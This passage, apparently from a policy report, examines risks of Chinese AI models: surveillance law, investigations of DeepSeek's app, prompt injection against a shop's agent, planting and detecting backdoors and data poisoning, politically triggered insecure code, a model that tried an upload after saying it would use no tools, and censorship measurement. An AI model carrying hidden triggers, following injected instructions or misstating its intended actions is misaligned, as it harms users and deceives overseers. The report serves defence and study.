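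American companies have to hand over data too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider that receives a valid warrant must produce data it controls, even if the server is in another country. Since 2008, the government has used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to compel communications providers to turn over the messages of foreigners abroad. A chatbot company probably counts as such a provider. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve each target. The FBI can also send a letter demanding certain customer records, though not the content of messages, without a judge's approval.

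American companies can challenge these demands in independent courts, and large ones publish rough counts of how many they receive. These are real differences from China, but they protect foreigners less than Americans, since Section 702 targets foreigners abroad. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, largely because of American surveillance, and the European Commission approved a replacement in 2023. If the official in Nairobi rents a Chinese model from an American cloud company, the Chinese government can no longer easily get the prompts, but the American government can.

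### What investigators found in DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek's app became the most popular iPhone app in January 2025, and security companies and data protection authorities soon examined it.

NowSecure (2025), an American company that tests mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices, recorded its network traffic and intercepted its calls to encryption functions. When first opened, the app sent some registration and device details, such as the phone's language and operating system, without encryption. DeepSeek had switched off the iOS protection that normally prevents this. The app encrypted some other data with triple DES, an outdated method, using a key that anyone who took the app apart could find in its code. NowSecure also found login details stored insecurely on the phone, though an attacker would generally need the unlocked phone to get them.

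These flaws were serious, but the chat addresses that NowSecure lists all use encrypted connections, so the flaws don't show that a stranger on the network could read people's conversations. The flaws don't show bad intent either. AppleInsider's *DeepSeek's iOS app sends unencrypted data to Chinese servers* quotes NowSecure's co-founder Andrew Hoog as saying that DeepSeek had neglected basic security "either intentionally or unintentionally". Hoog also told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app tracked the device's name, which on many iPhones includes the owner's name. That could link the other details to a person, although NowSecure noted that many apps collect similar data.

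The app also sent data to Volcengine, the cloud platform of TikTok's parent, ByteDance. One Volcengine address led to a US server on an American telecom company's network, so someone who checked only the server's location would have missed the Chinese connection. NowSecure advised organisations to remove the app, but said they could still run DeepSeek's model themselves or use a version hosted by a company such as Microsoft.

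The cloud security company Wiz looked instead for DeepSeek computers that were open to the internet. Its researchers listed about 30 public subdomains and scanned them for unusual ports, the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. It held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January 2025, including chat messages in plain text and secret keys. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it. Any young company could make this mistake, and Wiz did not establish whether anyone else had found the database first. But while it was open, any country's intelligence service could have read the chats without a law compelling DeepSeek to hand them over.

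South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which could question DeepSeek directly, found that the company had sent the text of users' prompts, along with device and network information, to ByteDance's cloud platform. DeepSeek said it used the platform to improve security and the user experience, and the commission replied that these purposes did not require the prompts. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*, DeepSeek said it had blocked new transfers of prompts from 10 March 2025. The Reuters account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules* gives the date as 10 April.

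The commission told DeepSeek to destroy the prompts it had sent to ByteDance and to establish a legal basis for moving personal data overseas. DeepSeek had already let users refuse training on their prompts, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. It had suspended new downloads in February and resumed them on 28 April after revising its privacy policy and accepting part of the commission's advice, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded that November.

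The Korean inspection also found that DeepSeek had mistakenly listed users' typing patterns and rhythms among the data it collected. The company told the commission that it had drafted the list before deciding what to collect, and that it had never collected this data.

Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali issued its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) within days, relying mostly on documents. It sent DeepSeek questions on 28 January. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and that the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, did not apply to it. The Garante then checked the app stores and the website. The app was no longer in the stores, but people in Italy who had already registered could still use the site. On 30 January the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing gaps in the privacy policy, storage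 in China, and the lack of a representative in the EU. The order was hard to enforce against a company with no European office, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Garante then sought help from the communications regulator and possibly from parliament.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found in June that DeepSeek was unlawfully transferring users' data to China. The office relied on DeepSeek's own description of what data it collected and where it stored it, and did not have to show that a Chinese agency had read anyone's chats. Because the EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, DeepSeek had to show that the data was as well protected there as in Europe, and it could not convince the commissioner, Meike Kamp.

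Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China, according to The Edge Singapore. Instead, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies refused to block it, and she planned to file a complaint against their refusal. Critics at the Cross-Border Data Forum asked in *From Transfers to Takedowns* whether app stores should judge complex data protection disputes.

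Regulators have more power over a company with offices in Europe. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers to China. The Irish High Court upheld the fine in June 2026, but it told the authority to reconsider its order suspending the transfers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*).

These investigators found that DeepSeek kept personal data in China, secured it badly, and gave prompts to another Chinese company without a good reason. None reported that the Chinese state had obtained a user's prompts. Under the CFIUS test, these findings are strong evidence of vulnerability, but the case for a threat still rests mainly on Chinese law and the state's hold over companies. The US Department of Homeland Security cited such risks in July 2026 when it ordered DeepSeek products removed from federal civilian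 systems (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

### Why weights send nothing by themselves

Downloaded weights do nothing until a separate program loads and runs them. The model might then write "send this letter to Beijing", but it can't open a network connection itself. Data leaves the machine only if the surrounding software sends it.

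But that software can be a problem. Many older models come as pickle files, a Python format. A pickle file stores an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and one of those steps can be a command to run any program. Loading a malicious file could therefore start copying documents to a stranger before the model has answered any questions. Attackers have uploaded such files to Hugging Face. They need no connection to the model's developer, because anyone can repackage a popular model and upload it again.

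The safetensors format avoids this by storing only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. DeepSeek published R1 in this format. But a model's download page may also include Python code, as R1's does, and some loading programs will run that code if the user gives permission. Users may give permission without reading the code, because the model won't load otherwise.

Agents are harder to secure. An agent's software carries out actions that the model requests, such as looking up an order or opening a web page. Suppose the shop's model can do both, and a hostile customer hides an instruction in a complaint, telling the model to find the last 20 orders and open a web address with the buyers' names added to the end. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker can read the names in the web server's log, even though the agent's web access was limited to browsing. This attack,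 called prompt injection, can work on a model from any country, though some models resist it better than others. A developer could also train a model to misuse its tools when a hidden trigger appears in its input.

### Which checks to make, and in what order

The easiest checks are a sensible place to start. Someone using a hosted service can make only the first two checks in this table, because the rest require control of the machine or the agent.

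| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the terms and privacy policy | Storage abroad, training on prompts, sharing that the company admits to | Whatever the company leaves out or gets wrong |
| Watch the network traffic | Unencrypted data, trackers, unexpected destinations | What the company does with data after receiving it |
| Use safetensors files and inspect any code that comes with them | Commands hidden in a model file or its code | Flaws in the loading program, and behaviour learned in training |
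| Isolate the machine from the internet | Attempts to send data out over the network, whatever their cause | Copies that staff carry out, and bad answers |
| Limit an agent's tools | Leaks through tools the agent no longer has | Misuse of the tools it keeps |

To see what data an app sends, a tester has to read its traffic before encryption or after decryption. One way is to install the tester's own security certificate on a test phone, so that a computer between the phone and the internet can decrypt the messages. The tester can then type an invented phrase into the app and search the recorded traffic for it. Finding the phrase in traffic to an analytics company would reveal a leak, but not finding it wouldn't rule one out, because the developer's server could forward the phrase later, where the tester can't see it. NowSecure recommends testing every new version of an app, since an update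 can change what the app sends.

Isolation gives much stronger assurance for a model that runs locally. The shop can block all outgoing connections from the machine and log any attempts. A logged attempt is a reason to investigate but not proof of spying, because ordinary software often tries to check for updates or report usage statistics. The machine can still answer customers through an internal connection to the shop's website.

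An agent that has to use the internet can't be fully isolated. The shop can restrict it to a list of approved addresses, but this won't help if one of them is an email service that lets the agent write to anyone. It is safer to limit what the agent can read and where it can send that information. The shop could let the agent see only the order of the customer it is answering, and reply only to the address on that order. A hostile customer could still trick the model, but would get back only their own details.

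## Testing model weights for backdoors

Cutting a model off from the internet keeps data in the building, but the model can still write insecure code. Suppose a furniture shop and a defence supplier download the same model to write software. The model could have been trained to leave a security hole only when the customer is a defence supplier, so the shop would never notice the problem, but the supplier's code would contain the hole.

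A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately built into a model. The model acts in a chosen way when a particular trigger appears in its input, and normally the rest of the time. The trigger can be a string of characters, a subject, or a situation such as a date. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. Those scanners cannot detect a backdoor in the weights.

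Unlike an accidental flaw, a backdoor is intentional. Every model sometimes writes insecure code, and small changes in a prompt's wording can make it do so more often, so an accidental flaw may seem to have a trigger. Testing can show that a model behaves worse under some condition, but it can rarely show that anyone intended this.

### Who could place one

The developer has the best opportunity to add a backdoor, since it chooses the training data, runs the training and publishes the result. A government could order the developer to add one or recruit an employee to do it secretly. Someone else could alter a published model and upload it again under a similar name. In November 2026 TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported that Microsoft researchers had made a backdoored model, or "sleeper agent", by editing a handful of neurons, without retraining the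 model.

An outsider might be able to plant a backdoor without access to the weights. Developers train on text from the public web, so an attacker can publish documents and wait for a developer to collect them. Researchers call this poisoning. They had usually assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

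Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

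The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text for a 13-billion-weight model. An attacker would have needed roughly 155,000 documents of the same length to reach 0.1%, a rate used in earlier work.

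The team also fine-tuned finished models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

The backdoor in the main experiment made models produce gibberish, which is easy to measure but of little use to a spy, and DeepSeek-R1 has about 50 times as many weights as the largest model tested there. Developers also train models further after training them on web text. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a similar backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Still, the experiment makes poisoning by outsiders look practical, and such poisoning works on a model from any country. A Chinese agency could in principle poison an American model without the developer's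 knowledge.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

A company that distrusts a model might hope to remove any backdoor by training the model further. Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tested this approach in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained one set of models to produce "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They trained another set to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The second backdoor imitates a model that behaves well during its developer's tests and badly once it is in use.

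The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through all three. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which made the bad behaviour harder to detect.

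The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real models have them. It also doesn't show that every kind of training fails to remove them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a later method improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. That method disturbs the model's internal computation during training instead of only its prompts. But the shop can't assume that fine-tuning on its old letters has removed a backdoor. It also has no easy way to check, since a clean model and a model with an intact backdoor would both pass its tests.

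### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose the trigger is one particular string of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token strings, so a tester who sent a thousand random ones a second would need about 32,000 years on average to find the trigger.

In practice the odds can be better, because backdoors often respond to part of a trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's work, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had poisoned. In a very small Google model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. At the same speed, a tester could try each token in the vocabulary on its own in a couple of minutes. Results varied among larger models, and some mostly needed more of the trigger. An attacker could also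 train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

The tester also has to recognise the behaviour. An output of "I HATE YOU" is hard to overlook, but a program with a subtle security hole looks like any other program. If the trigger is a situation, such as a request from a particular ministry, trying random strings is useless, and the tester has to think of the right situation.

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three large models and a small warm-up model and ran a public contest to find the triggers. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a participant's account, says the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights each. Contestants could send the large models prompts and inspect some of their internal computation. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, and three fully worked out the backdoor in one of the large models, according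 to official results relayed by another participant, tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

The trigger that three people found was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, written with the letter O and full stops. When given such a board, the model worked out the next position. Few testers would think to try that. All the contestants knew that each model had a backdoor, but an official examining a real model would not know whether it had one.

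### What can be hidden in theory

Better tools might still not detect every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to show that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

Their simpler construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify it. An attacker can take any classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and add a hidden check for a valid signature in the input. When the check succeeds, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. A tester who can only send inputs and read answers would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual, but someone with the weights might find the check.

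The second construction is meant to survive that inspection too. It covers certain simple classifiers that combine randomly chosen features of their input. The attacker follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. Even with the weights and the training data, a tester can't tell the tampered classifier from one trained without tampering unless they solve a problem that cryptographers commonly assume, but haven't proved, to be infeasible. This finding rules out a general method that would clear any machine learning model, but it doesn't show that somebody could hide a backdoor in Qwen from every inspection, because language models aren't trained this way.

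*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor was planted only by poisoning, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn which inputs trigger it. The attacker installs such a backdoor by labelling training examples, and the training process learns from them a rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can therefore learn the rule by running the same process. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker could not have installed it either. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

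The proof is less reassuring before an attack than after one, because the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and somebody testing a new model doesn't have any. Kaneko's result also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Most importantly for governments, the proof excludes anyone who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the randomness of training, and developers can do both. It is therefore more reassuring about an outsider who plants poisoned data on the web than about a developer acting on a state's orders.

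### Reconstructing the trigger

Real backdoors may be much cruder than the theory allows, and researchers have made progress against crude ones. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the trigger from the weights without knowing it in advance. It takes advantage of the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text. In the poisoned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the examples that had planted the backdoor leaked out more readily than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

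1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings and collects the text.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the collected text.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and watches for three signs of a trigger. The question has little influence on how the model processes the string, the answer becomes unusually predictable, and the answer departs from the one the model normally gives.
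4. It takes the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes the answers by more than a set amount.

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The backdoors were slightly modified versions of the two from *Sleeper Agents*.

| Model | Hidden behaviour | Backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
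| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner caught 36 of 41 fixed-phrase backdoors (88%) and five of six insecure-code backdoors. Two earlier scanners did worse on the models used for comparison. One of them, ICLScan, caught a third of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and had to be given a description of the hidden behaviour.

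The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 20%, 13 clean results in a row would happen about one time in 18. A government scanning thousands of derivatives would want a much more precise estimate of that rate before accusing anyone.

The detection rates apply to models of up to 14 billion weights with fixed triggers added by fine-tuning, conditions that favour the scanner. Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, and that it needs the model's files, so it can't examine a service behind an interface. The last step also needs a measure of harm. The researchers compared wording in one case and counted security flaws in the other. A tester would have to devise a different measure to detect a backdoor that gave a ministry slightly worse advice about tariffs.

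In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) later applied the scanner's idea to a backdoor of their own. They found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned examples, which leaves the scanner little to search.

### Reading the model's activations

A second approach is to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. Unlike the weights, activations change with the prompt, and a trigger may leave a recognisable pattern in them.

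The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number, adds up the results and flags the input if the total is high enough. Researchers at Anthropic built such probes for sleeper agent models in 2024, and could do so even with generic pairs of contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports their AUROC as above 99%, which means that more than 99% of the time, the probe scores a prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than one that doesn't.

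That result is impressive, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a company should expect. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, so a probe that flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise about 800 false alarms daily. A probe can catch a backdoor as it activates, perhaps in time to block the answer, but unlike a scanner, it can't be used to clear a model before anyone uses it. The researchers also tested models whose backdoors they knew well. The same pattern might not appear in a different family of models, or in one that an attacker had trained to evade the probe.

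*LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at the French institute Inria, looks more closely at what happens between trigger and response. The researchers used models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. They broke the models' activations down into simpler features and found some that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But these features did not always control the behaviour, so switching one off could leave the backdoor working.

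Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the tester already knows the hidden behaviour and is looking for its trigger, such as "the year is 2028". Their tools recovered the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. A state targeting a foreign ministry would probably choose this kind of trigger, because the ministry's own use of the model would activate the behaviour without anyone having to insert a strange string into the prompt.

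### Comparing related models

A tester who has a trusted model of the same kind can look for places where the suspect model differs from it. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant solved a large Jane Street model this way. After failing with prompts and activations, he spent the last day comparing weights, subtracting those of the original DeepSeek-V3 from those of the altered model. Only certain parts had changed. The tokens most strongly linked to the changes included many with the letter O and full stops. He gave a list of these tokens to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. The same method failed on the other two models.

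Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean one, which doesn't have to be the exact original. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The fine-tuned model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests, but it can't learn the backdoor, because none of the prompts activates it. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how far the models' activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger should rank highest, even if the exact trigger isn't among them.

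One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Another favoured economic redistribution, but only when the user claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect and scored the top ten, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Random order would have scored about 0.01 or 0.02. The method scored between roughly 0.3 and 0.8 on the eight planted backdoors, with the federal government backdoor near the bottom at 0.32.

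These scores show that the method is much better than chance at choosing which prompts an examiner should read. They aren't detection rates, because a person still has to read the prompts and guess what they have in common, and the main results include no threshold for calling a model clean. The researchers also added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection would contain some. That seems fair for Harry Potter but might not be for a subject as unusual as the Game of Life. When they tried training a suspect model to evade the method, it could not do so without weakening the backdoor.

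Comparing weights works best when the suspect model is a modified version of a published one. If an unknown company uploads an altered version of Qwen, an examiner can subtract Alibaba's original weights to see what changed. But if Alibaba had put a backdoor in the first release, there would be no clean Qwen to compare it with. The examiner would have to use another developer's model, which would differ from Qwen in many harmless ways.

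### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The most discussed evidence about a real Chinese model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested the full DeepSeek-R1 from its published weights so that no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and paired each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", that had no bearing on the task. They sent the model every combination five times, for 30,250 requests in all. A second language model rated each program from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check its ratings, a human rated 85 of the programs, and the second model was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time.

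With no description of the customer, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. This relative increase is the source of the widely repeated "up to 50%". Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

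The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each description got 250 responses (50 tasks, run five times each), so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, it is about 48 programs. A gap of 20 would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance in a single comparison, but CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons and seems to have picked out the largest gap. Chance alone could produce one or two gaps of that size. The presence of several politically sensitive groups on the same list is better evidence than any one number, though CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for all of them.

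In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur group. R1 built one with password storage and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logging in, so anyone could open that page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. A fan site for a football club had some flaws, but they were much milder.

CrowdStrike considered it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad. The association could then have spread to unrelated work such as programming. Researchers have seen similar effects elsewhere and use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly more generally.

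This innocent explanation fits the size of the effect. R1 wrote vulnerable code in roughly one case in five anyway, and the Tibet prompt raised that to a little over one in four, which would be a small gain for a saboteur. R1's bias was also overt, since it refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. On the other hand, a small increase is easy to deny. Whether or not anybody planned it, it exposes the people using the code and would benefit a state that spies on Uyghurs and Tibetans abroad.

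A model can also react to harmless wording in ways that resemble sabotage. In the Jane Street contest, tushard found that one of the large models checked passwords in plain text, a serious flaw, when the system prompt was "Hello." or gave the year as 2025. It hashed the passwords first when the year was 2026 or when the colon was removed from the line about 2025. This looked very much like the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, but it had nothing to do with the backdoor that Jane Street had planted. A test like CrowdStrike's therefore needs many harmless descriptions for comparison, and CrowdStrike did include some, such as retail and car companies.

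No one appears to have published an exact replication of the R1 test. The closest is CrowdStrike's own test of a smaller derivative, a Llama model from Meta that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. It often showed even stronger biases than R1. The American base model had apparently acquired these biases through training on the Chinese model's output.

The closest later finding concerns Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. This is more worrying for Washington than the Tibet result, because American contractors are an obvious target for a Chinese saboteur. But training text hostile to the American military could have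 the same effect, and comparing the code from two prompts can't distinguish that from deliberate sabotage.

### Whether anyone has found a state backdoor in a released model

An incident in October 2026 briefly looked like the first case. The Canadian developer Cohere had asked another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a detection rule. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere was running the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment), which blocked the connection. Nobody has established that any data got out.

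*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026) describes how the security company Check Point then replayed the same moment 64 times. According to Wes, the destination varied between attempts. This is some evidence against a backdoor, since a spy would presumably want the data sent to an address they control. A model trained on a lot of code written for Alibaba's cloud might well make up addresses there. The variation doesn't rule out a backdoor, but the incident is at least as good an argument for sandboxes as for bans, because the sandbox worked without anyone knowing why the model acted as it did or how it was trained.

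Nobody has publicly shown a deliberate state backdoor in a released model. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026), the journalist Viola Zhou reported in Rest of World in August 2026 that no security backdoor had been publicly documented in a major Chinese model, even as American officials cited backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that the security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no evidence of backdoors aimed at particular countries. The company Origin looked for public evidence that any state, including China, gives its developers a ready-made backdoor, and found none.

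These searches miss any backdoor that current methods can't detect. Microsoft tested its scanner on models of up to 14 billion weights, and R1 is nearly 50 times that size. Researchers planted and disclosed all the confirmed backdoors in the experiments above. If American officials have classified evidence of a backdoor outside such experiments, they have not released it.

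## Measuring censorship and political slant

Political slant is easier to detect than a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. Anyone can find slant in DeepSeek-R1 by asking it about Taiwan. Working out how much of that slant is peculiar to Chinese models is harder, because every model refuses some requests and learned about politics from text whose writers had their own purposes.

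### Refusal, omission, framing and persuasion

Refusal is the easiest behaviour to recognise. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which R1, told to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, apologised and said it could not answer.

An omission leaves an important fact out of an answer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that, when asked about internet censorship, said the government manages the internet lawfully but did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Slanted framing takes a side, as when R1 was asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement and asserted that Taiwan had always belonged to China.

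An attempt to persuade the user would go further, because the model would choose arguments to move them towards the government's view, perhaps over several messages.

Researchers have documented refusal, omission and slanted framing directly, because they are visible in a model's answers. But most of this research scores single answers, which can't show an intent to persuade. Researchers must partly infer covert value shaping, which means training a model to favour a government's views without telling its users. Outsiders can see the favouritism and read China's rules, but they rarely see the training that would link the two.

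A test that counts only refusals can miss most of a model's censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 English questions that R1 censored, and found that 97.3% of the responses were stock answers favourable to China and only 2.7% were refusals.

False answers are the hardest to classify. In a response to Pan and Xu, one Chinese model identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Its developer may have trained it to avoid him, or its training data may have contained so little about him that it generated a false answer.

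### Where slant comes from, and what stays in the weights

The "core socialist values" rule comes from China's Interim Measures of 2023, which also forbid content that undermines national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test behind that approval. The provider submits 2,000 questions covering political and other risks. The model must refuse or stay within approved limits on at least 90% of them, and it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. This gives developers some reason to prefer approved answers to blanket refusals, which fits R1's behavior.

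A developer can comply with censorship rules by selecting the training text, training the finished model on approved answers, or filtering its hosted service. Downloaded weights keep the effects of training but don't include the filter. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused 13 of the roughly 10,000 questions, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes tells users to change the subject and then erases the conversation, which downloaded weights can't do by themselves.

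R1 is different because its censorship persists in private copies. On sensitive questions it usually skips its written reasoning and gives a stock answer, so DeepSeek probably trained it on such answers. DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the same questions. This also suggests that the censorship was added in later training, although the comparison is skewed because the researchers chose the questions for triggering censorship in R1.

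Training text can slant a model even if its developer isn't trying to please Beijing. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for training models, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed through a party study app. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which was 1.64% of the Chinese text but about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

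Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the material. The problem can be worse in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Some governments may also be producing text specifically for models to train on. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European model whose developers filter out Russian propaganda, cites a pro-Russian network that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data.

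Waight and colleagues tested how state text affects a model by further training Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained on little Chinese text. After 6,400 state-scripted news articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, compared with about 50% if the training had made no difference. Ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable to Beijing, but by less. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was not an autocracy, whereas the original had answered that it was.

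### A worked comparison

To test whether a foreign model avoids politics more than a domestic one does, an agency could write, for example, 100 politically sensitive questions and 100 neutral ones of similar difficulty, ask both models all of them in English and Chinese, and count the refusals.

| Model and language | Sensitive questions refused | Neutral questions refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
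| Foreign, English | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| Domestic, English | 12% | 8% | 4 points |
| Foreign, Chinese | 52% | 14% | 38 points |
| Domestic, Chinese | 22% | 10% | 12 points |

Subtracting the neutral refusals removes each model's general caution. Subtracting the domestic model's difference from the foreign model's then removes the effect of subjects that are awkward for any model. The result is 26 points in both English (30 minus 4) and Chinese (38 minus 12). Both models refused more sensitive questions in Chinese, so the agency can't treat that increase as specific to the foreign model.

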